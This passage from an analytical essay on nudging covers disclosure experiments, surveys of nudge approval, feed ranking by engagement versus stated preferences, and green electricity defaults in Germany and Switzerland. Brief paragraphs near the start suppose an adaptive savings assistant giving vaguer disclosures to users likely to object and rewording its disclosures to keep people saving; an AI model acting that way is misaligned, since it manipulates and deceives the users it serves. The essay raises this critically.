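Disclosure did not reliably change the average donation, which was €4.27 without it and about €4.90 with it. Among the slower half, however, more than twice as many people kept the €10 default when the researchers explained it as when they did not. By contrast, people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire were more likely to abandon the default the longer they took, whether or not the researchers had disclosed it. Schütze and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the journal version, *Nudging* (2025).

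These findings are suggestive at best. The researchers randomly assigned the disclosures but not how long people took, and reading an extra sentence takes time, so the slower half may contain more of the people who read it. The €10 preset also had little effect even without disclosure, so disclosure had little to reduce. People who saw no preset amount gave €4.13 on average, and 17 percent of them gave everything. With about 125 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 16 percentage points or more in the share of people who gave the full amount.

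If some people do react badly to disclosure, an adaptive assistant that scores itself on savings could learn to give the clearest explanations to users who accept them and vaguer ones to users who might object. The people who most dislike steering would then be the least likely to know about it. To prevent this, the designer should decide what a disclosure contains and give everyone the same kind of information.

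### What an adaptive system would have to disclose

Michaelsen proposes that anyone using disclosure to protect people from manipulation should at least tell them that a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do. This may be enough for a pension default that treats every employee alike, but it leaves out most of what a person would want to know about a message an assistant has chosen for her. The table lists what the assistant would need to tell the woman about its evening message.

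| What she needs to know | What the assistant would tell her |
|---|---|
| Presence and aim | This message is meant to get you to move $200 into savings. |
| Data | I used your bank records and your calendar. |
| Timing | I chose tonight because you seemed tired. |
| Selection | Messages like this one have worked on people similar to you. |
| Commissioner | Your bank pays for this service and gains if you save with it. |
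| Way out | You can turn off evening messages or all messages here. |

If the system was exploring when it picked the guilt-laden message, an honest entry about selection would be that it picked the message at random to see how she would respond. The explanation should also come from the system's records, because a language model writing it afterward could offer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

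Few people would read six statements with every message. Koralus objects that identical notices become as useless as cookie banners, and the same objection applies to long ones. One compromise is a short line with each message ("sent tonight because you seemed tired") and a full record that she can open. But in several experiments, about half the participants misunderstood much simpler disclosures, so the designer would have to test whether users understood even the short line.

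The system also must not control the wording of the disclosure. A sentence explaining a default can influence people more than the default does, so a system that is allowed to rewrite the explanation will tend to find wording that keeps people saving. The disclosure would then be another nudge, and an especially effective one because it looks like honesty.

The pooled experiments didn't test disclosures of this kind. In most of them, every participant received the same statement about one default. They therefore don't show whether the woman would keep saving after learning that the assistant had used her tiredness, or how she would feel after the tenth such disclosure.

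A trial like the one proposed earlier for guilt-laden messages could test this by comparing an assistant that discloses its methods, one that doesn't, and no assistant. Suppose a reminder raises the chance of saving in a given month from 30 to 36 percent, as in the invented figures used earlier. Detecting that disclosure had halved this gain would take about 4,000 monthly observations per group, or roughly 700 people per group for six months. In practice it would take more, because a person's saving is similar from month to month. The researchers would also need to check what people understood and make sure that nobody kept saving just to please them.

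### Which nudges people approve of

People may object to a nudge even if it works just as well after disclosure. Lucia Reisch and Sunstein surveyed six European countries about 15 policies on health, energy and social welfare, most of them nudges. *Which Europeans like nudges?* (Loibl, Sunstein and colleagues, 2017) reports that people approved of 9.6 of the 15 on average, with country averages from 7.8 in Denmark to 10.7 in Italy. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so many people rejected more than five or six policies.

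Some of those rejections are little evidence of how people view nudging, because the list included subliminal advertising, which the researchers added to see where people would draw the line. Respondents could only approve or disapprove of each "hypothetical policy", so the results don't distinguish mild from strong support. Loibl and colleagues studied four of the countries in more detail and found that the most divisive policies tended to involve current political issues such as eating meat.

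Surveys generally find that most people accept nudges that work automatically, such as defaults, as well as nudges that inform them or prompt them to think, but that people prefer the second kind. Michaelsen points out that many of these comparisons don't isolate the reason for the preference. If a survey compares automatic enrollment in a medical plan with information about the plan's benefits, for example, someone who prefers the information may like its openness or may simply not want to be enrolled.

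A nudge's purpose affects whether people approve of it at least as much as its type does. *The impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation* (Rafaï, Ribaillier and Jullien, 2022) cites Sunstein and Reisch's conclusion that most people have no view about nudging in general and judge each nudge by its aims and effects. People usually find a default that enrolls them in retirement saving more acceptable than one that adds a carbon fee to a plane ticket.

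People's approval of a nudge also depends partly on how effective they think it is, and they are often wrong about that. In one American study, people thought defaults were less effective than reminders, although tests have tended to find the reverse. Telling people how well a nudge works tends to make them more favorable toward it, especially if it needs little thought. Because correcting a factual belief can raise or lower approval, a single survey is an unreliable basis for policy.

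Most of these surveys ask about policies for the public. Natalie Gold and colleagues asked about nudges people could use to change their own behavior, in areas such as diet and smoking. This is closer to the woman's situation, though she would be judging an assistant she already uses. The researchers told some participants how a nudge was supposed to work and others how it might backfire. According to Rafaï and colleagues, the first explanation slightly increased approval for two of the five nudges.

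van den Akker and Sunstein focused on money. They recruited 2,100 Australians, analyzed the answers of 1,891, and wrote 18 descriptions of financial interventions that a bank had tried or considered. Each description had two versions, one of which explained how the intervention worked on people's behavior. Participants read eight of the resulting 36 scenarios and rated their agreement with six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

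| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I approve of it | 3.50 |
| I see clear benefits | 3.54 |
| I find it ethical | 3.51 |
| I find it manipulative | 2.99 |
| I would use it | 3.26 |
| I would use it if my bank offered it | 3.20 |

van den Akker and Sunstein describe people as highly supportive, but an approval rating of 3.50 is halfway between neutral and "agree". They also conclude that people did not, on average, find the interventions manipulative. A rating of 2.99 is neutral, and with a standard deviation of 1.2 it must include a good many people who did find them manipulative.

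Explaining how an intervention worked made no detectable difference to any rating. The researchers suspect that the shorter descriptions had already made its purpose clear. People gave higher ratings to interventions that encouraged saving than to those that encouraged spending less, and they were more willing to use savings defaults than other interventions, by about 0.2 points. Those who knew more about finance found the interventions less manipulative but were also less willing to use them, perhaps because they felt they didn't need the help.

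### Who does the steering, and with what data

van den Akker and Sunstein found that naming the bank reduced people's willingness to use an intervention by only 0.065 points on the five-point scale. That seems surprisingly little for an industry that many people distrust. But participants answered the question about their own bank alongside one that named no provider, which may have encouraged similar answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and employs van den Akker. That doesn't invalidate the result, but the bank had an interest in it.

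Other research suggests that who proposes a nudge matters more. People trust interventions proposed by researchers more than those proposed by government. In an American study, support for the same kind of intervention depended on whether participants were told it was chosen by a politician they favored or one they opposed. People seem to be judging the designer's intentions. These are hard to see in an AI assistant, because its maker, whoever commissioned it and its user may all want different things.

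Consulting the people a nudge affects is one way to try to build trust, but it may not make the nudge more acceptable. Rafaï and colleagues asked 171 people to rate four nudges, including a smaller default amount of sugar in a university's coffee machines. Some participants read that representatives of the people affected had been consulted. The results were mixed, and mentioning the consultation could even lower a nudge's acceptability. The sample was small, and it was unrepresentative because the researchers recruited participants by sharing a link on social media.

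People can react much more strongly when a nudge uses their personal data. Van den Akker and Sunstein describe how the Dutch bank ING used customers' transactions to work out who had recently become a parent, so it could encourage them to buy financial products for their babies. The plan caused public outrage, and the Dutch regulator warned other institutions about the practice.

van den Akker and Sunstein also suggest a more helpful use of such data. A bank might notice that a customer has a large credit card debt and often shops online at night, then show her how much she has spent and how much interest she could save by paying down the debt. This closely resembles the savings assistant, including its attention to her habits at night. They write that researchers don't yet know how comfortable people are with highly personalized interventions, or which data they would accept for the purpose.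 Older research found that people accepted little beyond their age and gender. Approval of ordinary reminders and defaults therefore can't stand in for approval of an assistant that reads someone's calendar.

### Whether a majority can authorize steering someone who disagrees

Loibl and colleagues present public support as relevant to the charge that nudges fail to respect people's autonomy. It is most relevant when everyone has to face the same default. Suppose that 70 of 100 new employees want to join a pension plan and 30 don't, and that half of those given the wrong default never change it. Automatic enrollment leaves 15 people saving against their wishes, while an opt-in form leaves 35 without the pension they wanted. Unless the employer asks everyone, it has to choose one of these defaults, and the one that matches the majority's preference does less harm.

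That is an argument about reducing mistakes, and it gives nobody authority over the 15. It is also weaker for an AI assistant, which can easily ask each user. A doctor still needs each patient's consent to a treatment, even if 90 percent of patients approve of it.

Majorities may also approve of nudges partly because they expect the nudges to affect other people. van den Akker and Sunstein cite a review of policies on health behavior, which found that support was highest among people who did not engage in the behavior. Nonsmokers, for example, were more supportive of measures against smoking. Other studies found that people support policies more when researchers justify them by their effect on people in general than by their effect on the respondent, and that people expect nudges to work better on others than on themselves. A nonsmoker's approval is therefore not evidence that a smoker has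 consented. Even in the Australian survey, where the interventions concerned everyday spending and saving, people's approval of the interventions was higher than their desire to use them.

Surveys are also limited because respondents read a description of the nudge, usually including its purpose, before they judge it. At most, their approval supports a nudge that the people affected can also read about, so it can't support a message that depends on the recipient not knowing why it arrived.

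A majority imposes little on a dissenter who knows about a default and can opt out in a minute. That defense is weaker when she hasn't noticed the steering, or when, like many people, she never gets around to changing a default she dislikes. A majority may have a claim to influence choices that mainly affect others, such as vaccination, but that claim rests on preventing harm, not on what the dissenter wants for herself.

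If someone hasn't expressed a preference, a survey can help an assistant decide what to offer first. The Australian results, for example, would favor suggesting an automatic transfer before a warning about spending. But if the woman has told the assistant that she doesn't want evening messages, other savers' approval doesn't give it permission to send them.

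## Feeds that rank by what users say they want

A savings assistant sends its user a few messages a month, while a social media platform picks nearly every post she sees, usually without asking what she wants from it. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click on a post, reply to it or keep watching. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with posts near the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterward that they dislike them. This is a say–do gap on a very large scale. Platforms have started to ask users what they want and use the answers in ranking.

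Companies rarely publish how they rank feeds by what users say they want. One of the best accounts is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). It reports what 18 participants, most of them from seven large platforms, agreed on at a one-day workshop, and adds the available public evidence.

### How a platform puts posts in order

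For each post it might show, the platform makes several predictions about what the user would do, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. It puts the post with the highest total first. Real formulas often add hundreds of other terms to this basic sum.

Suppose the woman who wants to save also scrolls through videos in the evening. Her feed scores each video, giving 1 point for a click, 5 for a reply and 0.2 for each minute of watching. The figures in the table are invented. The survey column gives the chance that she would say yes if the platform asked her, "Was this worth your time?" The last column adds that chance to the score, with a weight of 1.

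| Video | Click | Reply | Minutes watched | Survey "yes" | Engagement score | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians shouting at each other | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Clothes in a sale | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A week of cheap dinners | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.22 |

Ranking by engagement puts the argument first and the dinners last. Adding the survey answer reverses the order. But if the survey answer had a weight of only 0.4, the scores would be 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80, and the order wouldn't change. A platform can truthfully say it considers what users want and still show them the same posts.

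Engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter kept on a mostly chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users such a feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. One reading is that people prefer the engagement feed, since they use it more.

### Staying longer and being worse off

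Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why people may not want more of what they consume heavily. They compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has almost emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

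Their model gives the user an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post there is a probability p that it hooks the impulsive side, and then she goes on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. While she is interested, a post is worth v to her on average, and her interest survives each post with probability q. Her time is worth W per post elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits at all, then on average

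posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted to see. The second covers the posts she saw after she'd had enough, each of which gives her no benefit and a loss of W. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts seen | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
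| Posts that hold her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More moreish posts | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Past her limit | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the platform sees a user go from five posts to six, but she is better off in one case and worse off in the other. If the platform keeps making posts more moreish because engagement keeps rising, it ends up near p = 0.71, where she sees 7.5 posts and gets nothing out of the visit. If it goes a little further, she quits altogether, which is how the model accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

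The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but mistakes what they do for what they want, so removing advertising wouldn't by itself solve the problem. A post that makes people want to keep scrolling isn't always bad, since they may also enjoy it more. Engagement and value can then rise together, up to a point.

Surveys help because they add information that behavior doesn't contain. If the woman says she wanted to see five posts and the log shows six, the extra post implies p is about 0.5. A platform could also ask people to rate each visit. If ratings fall as visits get longer, the content is probably more like chips than salad. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing regretted time, because a person who never visits has no regrets.

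The model treats only the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, an assumption questioned in the debate about a hidden rational self. It also assumes that people correctly predict how worthwhile a visit will be and stay away if it won't be. People with a strong habit may not, in which case their overuse could last much longer than the model implies.

### Products that look better than they are

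The woman in that model knows what is good for her but can't stop. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies a user who doesn't yet know what is good for her. A platform offers her one of several products at a time and sets its price. Each product is good or bad, and a bad one eventually disappoints her. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or a delayed downside hides the problem for a while.

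Suppose an ordinary bad product takes a month on average to disappoint a user. If gloss lasts a week on average, a glossy bad product takes about five weeks. If gloss lasts a year, it takes thirteen months, and the platform can keep selling to her in the meantime.

Before AI, in this model, neither she nor the platform knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can tell from the behavior of similar customers. Only bad products are glossy, so the platform could steer her away from them. When gloss fades quickly, it does roughly that, and both gain. When gloss lasts, the platform earns more by offering her the glossy products first, and she ends up worse off than before AI. Adding products then harms her further, because the platform has more chances to find a profitable glossy one. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) report the same three results in the published version.

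These results depend on the user not realizing that the platform knows about the gloss. If she did, she would be suspicious of the recommendation itself. The model is also theoretical, so it can't show how much of what people see online is glossy.

Surveys taken soon after viewing can miss harm that appears later. If a user watches a slick video promoting a bad investment and the platform asks her that evening whether it was worth her time, she will probably say yes. Ranking by her answer would then bring her more such videos. To learn that the video had misled her, the platform would have to ask again after the investment had gone wrong.

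### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far an engagement feed departs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, before the person saw them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

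For each tweet, participants judged what the author felt, said what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
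| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm picked were angrier than the chronological ones, and people wanted them less. The chronological tweets came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts doesn't explain the difference. Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The audit is therefore good evidence that engagement and stated wishes diverge on politics, but weak evidence that they diverge on other topics.

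Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, giving 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier.

The improvement had a drawback, because the feed became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Readers saw less hostility toward their own side but about the same amount toward the other side. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how the tweets affected readers' opinions of either side.

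This drawback may arise partly because there were few tweets to choose from. Half of them were there because Twitter's algorithm had picked them, and people might welcome civil tweets from the other side if any were available. In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward an out-group. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the feed was no longer based only on what users said they wanted, because the researchers had decided that hostility was bad.

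The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the audit covers one point in time. The algorithm also influences what people write and whom they follow, so it affected the chronological feed too.

### What platforms report about survey answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. They show a survey question to a small random sample of users and train a model on the answers to predict everyone else's. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2. If half of all posts are worth a user's time and the model splits them into a higher-ranked half and a lower-ranked half, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60 percent of the higher-ranked posts are worth her time, compared with 40 percent of the lower-ranked ones. The predictions are therefore useful over thousands of posts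 but unreliable for any single post.

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with users coming back over the long term, though others weren't. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. The evidence was better for quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who is viewing it. When Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, the group was seeing about 0.4 percent more posts after a month but was less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time fell by 0.5 percent in three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily have made the wrong decision in these cases.

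*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked users about short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users said that only 48.3 percent of the videos Meta's earlier rules had picked as matching their interests actually did. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

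Meta also says that more people kept using the service, though its post doesn't give the size of the gain. The results fit the view that asking users is good for them and for the company, but they come from the company itself and depend on what it asked. A person can truthfully say that a video of clothes on sale matches her interests while wishing she hadn't watched it. Asking about interests reveals poor guesses about her taste, but is unlikely to reveal the regret that concerns Kleinberg and colleagues.

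### Telling a platform in words

Since late 2025, platforms have also begun to let users say what they want without waiting for a survey. That December, Instagram launched Your Algorithm, a tool for its short videos that lets people type in topics, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls*. In February 2026, Meta's text-based network, Threads, added a feature called Dear Algo (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and Threads adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Сизов (2026), in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, reports that a private version followed in June, with a choice of one, three or seven days.

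YouTube separates the two kinds of ranking more fully. HotNews.ro's *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou”* describes YouTube's Custom Feeds, which Google's Gemini model builds from a user's written description, such as 30-to-40-minute podcasts for the commute. The custom feed appears beside the ordinary home page, and the user can return to the home page at any time.

In October 2026 Facebook began letting people say in their own words what they want more or less of. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) promises that recommendations will respond within the same session. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, gives the example of someone who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, a distinction that would be hard to infer from clicks. She adds that Facebook's ranking systems still decide what appears.

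Platforms also decide which preferences users can express. When Instagram extended its tool to the main feed in June 2026, people couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). That is an odd omission for a tool meant to give users control, since following an account is the clearest way for them to tell a platform what they want to see.

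A request on Threads lasts three days, which suits a basketball playoff better than a long-term goal. If the woman asked for fewer shopping videos because she is saving until June, she would have to repeat the request every few days, while the platform would keep learning from her clicks whether or not she renewed it. The expiry date protects her from a request she has forgotten, but the feed then returns to engagement ranking without asking whether she wants to renew it.

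Most people may not tell a feed what they want, even when they can. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. Participants hoped that an AI assistant would help because people could explain what they want in their own words, but doubted that users who don't press a button would write a sentence.

### Serving her or steering her

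Defenders of a feed that ranks by what users say they want can say that it only serves its user. If a woman says she would rather see cheap dinners than clothes, the platform puts the dinners first. A critic can reply that she would have clicked on the clothes, that a click is also a choice, and that the platform is steering her by hiding what she would have chosen. The critic can add that she is in no position to complain, because she doesn't know what she missed.

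The critic is right that this is steering, but engagement ranking hides the dinners just as effectively. A platform with far more posts than anyone can read has to hide most of them, so both sides need a reason for preferring one record of her wishes to the other. Sugden, who doubts that people have one true set of preferences, would probably say that her wish to look at clothes tonight is as much her own as her plan to save. That is a fair point about a search she typed herself, but it is less convincing about a video that started playing on its own, because she didn't choose it over anything.

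How well the defense works also depends on whether she said anything. If she wrote "fewer shopping videos until June", the platform is following an instruction, as the consent view requires. If she answered a survey about one video, she gave an opinion, and probably didn't know what the platform would do with it. Most users at any given time have done neither, so the platform predicts what they would say from their own behavior and other people's answers. Meta's model for short videos takes its existing predictions about each user as inputs, so much of what it treats as her stated interest comes from her clicks, not from anything she said.

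Survey answers are sparse, and some people respond more readily than others. Meta weights the responses to correct for this difference, but it still lists survey bias among the problems to solve. Wording also affects the results. People often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales most answers are 4 or 5, which is why YouTube once offered choices running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

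Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use this sensitivity by experimenting with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but the company should defend it as its own decision.

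Asking users about single posts also doesn't measure how much time they want to spend in total. Someone can want to see each of sixty videos but not want to spend two hours watching them. The limits people set on their own phone use address total time directly, whereas a better ranking could increase it by removing the dull videos that used to prompt them to stop.

Neither side has much evidence about welfare. In experiments, large changes to ranking have usually moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to study a change meant to promote meaningful social contact, and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Effects that spread through everyone's behavior wouldn't appear in such comparisons, so the results don't show that feeds are harmless.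 But they give little support to claims that a particular ranking makes people's lives better.

A separate feed like YouTube's avoids part of the dispute, because the woman can switch between the feed she asked for and the one based on her clicks, and compare them. The experiment with the switchable YouTube app suggests that people like having this choice. She still needs a way to find out what the custom feed leaves out, such as a list of the videos it moved furthest down.

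### Who sets the weights

In the three-video example, the platform decides whether the woman's answer gets a weight of 0.4 or 1, and so whether it changes anything. Meta says videos with high predicted interest get a "modest boost". When it announced its new written controls, Meta didn't say how much a user's words count relative to the thousands of other signals it uses.

Companies judge the weights in a ranking formula largely by whether users come back, so the formula includes users' stated wishes partly as a way to keep them. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms often try to estimate which weights would retain the most users over the long term, but that nobody agrees on how to do it. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights, and past data mixes up the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

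That isn't necessarily bad for her. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, her reflective side decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of value than the length of a visit. But they show only that she values a visit at least slightly more than staying away. Anything that brings her in without her deciding to visit, such as a video embedded on another site, weakens that evidence.

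The platform could instead let her set the weight herself, with a slider between what she clicks on and what she says she wants. TikTok already has sliders for how much she sees of broad topics such as sport and food, but they don't change how much her clicks count. Even then, the slider's starting position would matter more than her ability to move it. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid the number of likes on their posts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35 percent left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

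## Green defaults and nudges toward moral ideals

Unlike hiding like counts, making renewable power the default electricity plan usually raises bills for customers who leave the setting alone, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that one household's switch keeps a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air each year, and that a ton does $100 of damage spread evenly over eight billion people. The household's own share of the benefit is about a millionth of a cent a year.

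Automatic pension enrollment is easier to defend than a green default because the saver gets the money. A green default, like a default that donates to charity, takes a little from the person to benefit others. Steering is usually defended on the grounds that it makes people better off by their own judgment, but that defense covers these defaults only if being better off includes living up to one's ideals.

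### Reasons to steer someone at her own expense

One justification for green defaults is that people already profess the ideal. *Green defaults* (Pichert and Katsikopoulos, 2008) reports that people say they prefer green electricity but generally don't buy it, even where it is available. A green default could close this gap. But that argument applies only to people who hold the ideal, and only at a price they would accept, since someone who says she cares about the climate hasn't agreed to pay any particular surcharge.

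A second justification is preventing harm to others, which doesn't depend on what the person being nudged believes. But Sunstein and Reisch (2014) usually prefer asking people to choose, rather than setting a green default, when the designer lacks information, when interest groups may be maneuvering for advantage, or when the harm to others is small. A nudge is also an odd way to prevent harm, because anyone who doesn't care about the harm can opt out. The cost then falls on people who care and people who didn't notice the default, whereas a carbon tax charges everyone according to how much they pollute.

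The third justification is that a majority wants the default, which counts for more here because other people bear the consequences of her choice. But Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, points out that defaults also shape preferences. People who have had conventional power for years may approve of a green default less than they otherwise would, and a green default may gain approval by staying in place. Approval may also come from people who don't mind the cost. *Which nudges get support* (2025), a small survey of 135 people, found that acceptance of sustainability nudges rose with income.

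Anyone who defends a green default by appealing to people's ideals has to show that it gives them roughly what they would have chosen themselves. If the defense is instead that the default prevents harm, they need evidence that it reduces emissions at a reasonable cost.

### Green electricity in Germany

Pichert and Katsikopoulos describe two real cases in which green power was the default and most customers kept it. In one of their laboratory experiments, more people chose the green supplier when it was the default than when the conventional one was. In another, people asked for more money to give up green electricity than they would pay to get it. Similarly, students in an earlier experiment asked for more money to sell a coffee mug they owned than others would pay to buy one, so we can't learn from either price how much people really value green power.

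*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports a later, much larger randomized trial on a German supplier's website. In Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future*, Lotz explains that about 40,000 households saw the same screens, with a button for power from 100 percent renewable sources. For half of them, the button was already selected. Clicking it immediately updated the price. Green power cost 0.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or around €10 a year for an average household. About 7 percent bought green power when they had to select it, compared with roughly 70 percent when it was already selected.

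To test whether most of the 70 percent had failed to notice the button, Ebeling and Lotz took 290 Americans from Mechanical Turk through the same screens and later asked some of them what they had chosen. Everyone who had actively selected green power remembered their choice, as did 84 percent of those who got it by default. Even if 16 percent of the German default customers were unaware of their contract, about 58 percent of households in that group would still have known they were buying green power, far more than the 7 percent who chose it when they had to opt in. But the Americans were making an imaginary purchase, and people can remember a choice without having weighed it.

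Voting data weaken the case that the default helped people act on an ideal. When households had to select green power themselves, more did so in areas with more support for Germany's Green Party. When green power was preselected, this link disappeared. If the default mainly helped people act on their convictions, we would expect a larger share of households to keep it in areas with more Green support. Instead, supporters and others seem to have kept it at about the same rate.

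Regional voting, however, is only a crude measure of what a household believes. In *The power of green defaults*, Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues used data on individual German households and found that people tend to keep green defaults, especially if they worry about climate change. Attitudes therefore probably matter somewhat, but many people with no particular commitment to green power also keep a default this cheap.

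### Swiss households and firms

The German trial recorded what people bought but didn't track whether they kept buying it. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) examines two Swiss suppliers that made renewable power the standard for existing customers, covering over 200,000 households and 8,000 firms. Around 80 percent of customers stayed with it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years. NFP Energie, a Swiss research program on energy, reports that about 80 percent of households and 70 percent of companies still had renewable power after five years.

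The green default didn't lead customers to use disproportionately more electricity, as it might have if buying clean power had made them feel entitled to waste it. This strengthens the harm-based defense of the default.

Persistence is weaker evidence that customers endorsed the default, since inertia also lasts for years. BBC News' *Climate change* reports that people stayed partly to avoid the hassle of switching. The amount of electricity customers used had only a weak effect on whether they stayed. When green power costs more per kilowatt-hour, heavy users pay a larger total premium, so we'd expect more of them to leave if people were comparing the cost with the benefit. Perhaps they thought the price was worth paying at any level of use, but it seems likelier that many never did the calculation. In firms, the person who handles the contract may not be the one who pays.

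### What the customers would have chosen

The best way to tell whether a default serves people's ideals is to ask the same people to choose without one. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, did this in a Swiss city where a single utility supplies every household. In 2013 the utility replaced its only contract with five, ranging from cheap and gray to expensive and green, and told customers by letter that they would get the middle one unless they asked to change. Four years later, over 75 percent of households still had the default. The researchers asked a random sample which of the five contracts they would choose now, with none preselected.

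Of the 1,362 people who answered every question, 892 had the default contract. Only 275 (31 percent) of these picked it in the survey, while 371 (42 percent) picked a cheaper, less green contract and 246 (28 percent) a greener, more expensive one. The default was therefore greener than some customers wanted and less green than others wanted. The table shows how default customers' answers varied with monthly household income in Swiss francs.

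| Monthly income | Would choose cheaper and grayer | Would choose the default | Would choose greener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6,000 | 50 percent | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 41 percent | 33 percent | 26 percent |
| Over 10,000 | 34 percent | 34 percent | 32 percent |

Poorer households and people with less education tended to know less about the choice, put it off more often, and more often saw the default as a recommendation. Ghesla and colleagues say the default acts like a hidden tax on the poor. It cost only one Swiss cent more per kilowatt-hour than the cheapest contract, or 30 francs a year for a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours. The default did cut emissions, but when Ghesla and colleagues counted customers' losses, the cost per ton of emissions avoided appeared higher than some recent estimates of the damage a ton does.

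Ghesla and colleagues think their results understate the default's effect across the city, because households that had opted out were more likely to answer. Default customers made up 77 percent of the households that received the survey but only 66 percent of those whose answers were used. The answers are also imprecise, since the choices were hypothetical and only 16 percent of households replied. Of the 470 respondents who didn't have the default, and so had presumably picked their contract, 40 percent chose a different one in the survey. Most of them had a cheap contract and said they would prefer a greener one, which suggests some gave the answer that sounded better. If default customers did the same, the share who actually wanted something cheaper may be above 42 percent. *Defaults in Green Electricity Markets* (Ghesla 2017), an earlier laboratory experiment with real incentives, also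 found that green defaults with a small surcharge did not match people's preferences.

The survey also shows why a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that customers support the default. In the whole sample, 76 percent of people had the default contract or a greener one, but only 53 percent chose such a contract when nothing was preselected. A supplier that looked only at its opt-out rate would also miss demand for greener power, since 28 percent chose a contract greener than the default and only 11 percent had one.

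### Asking people to choose

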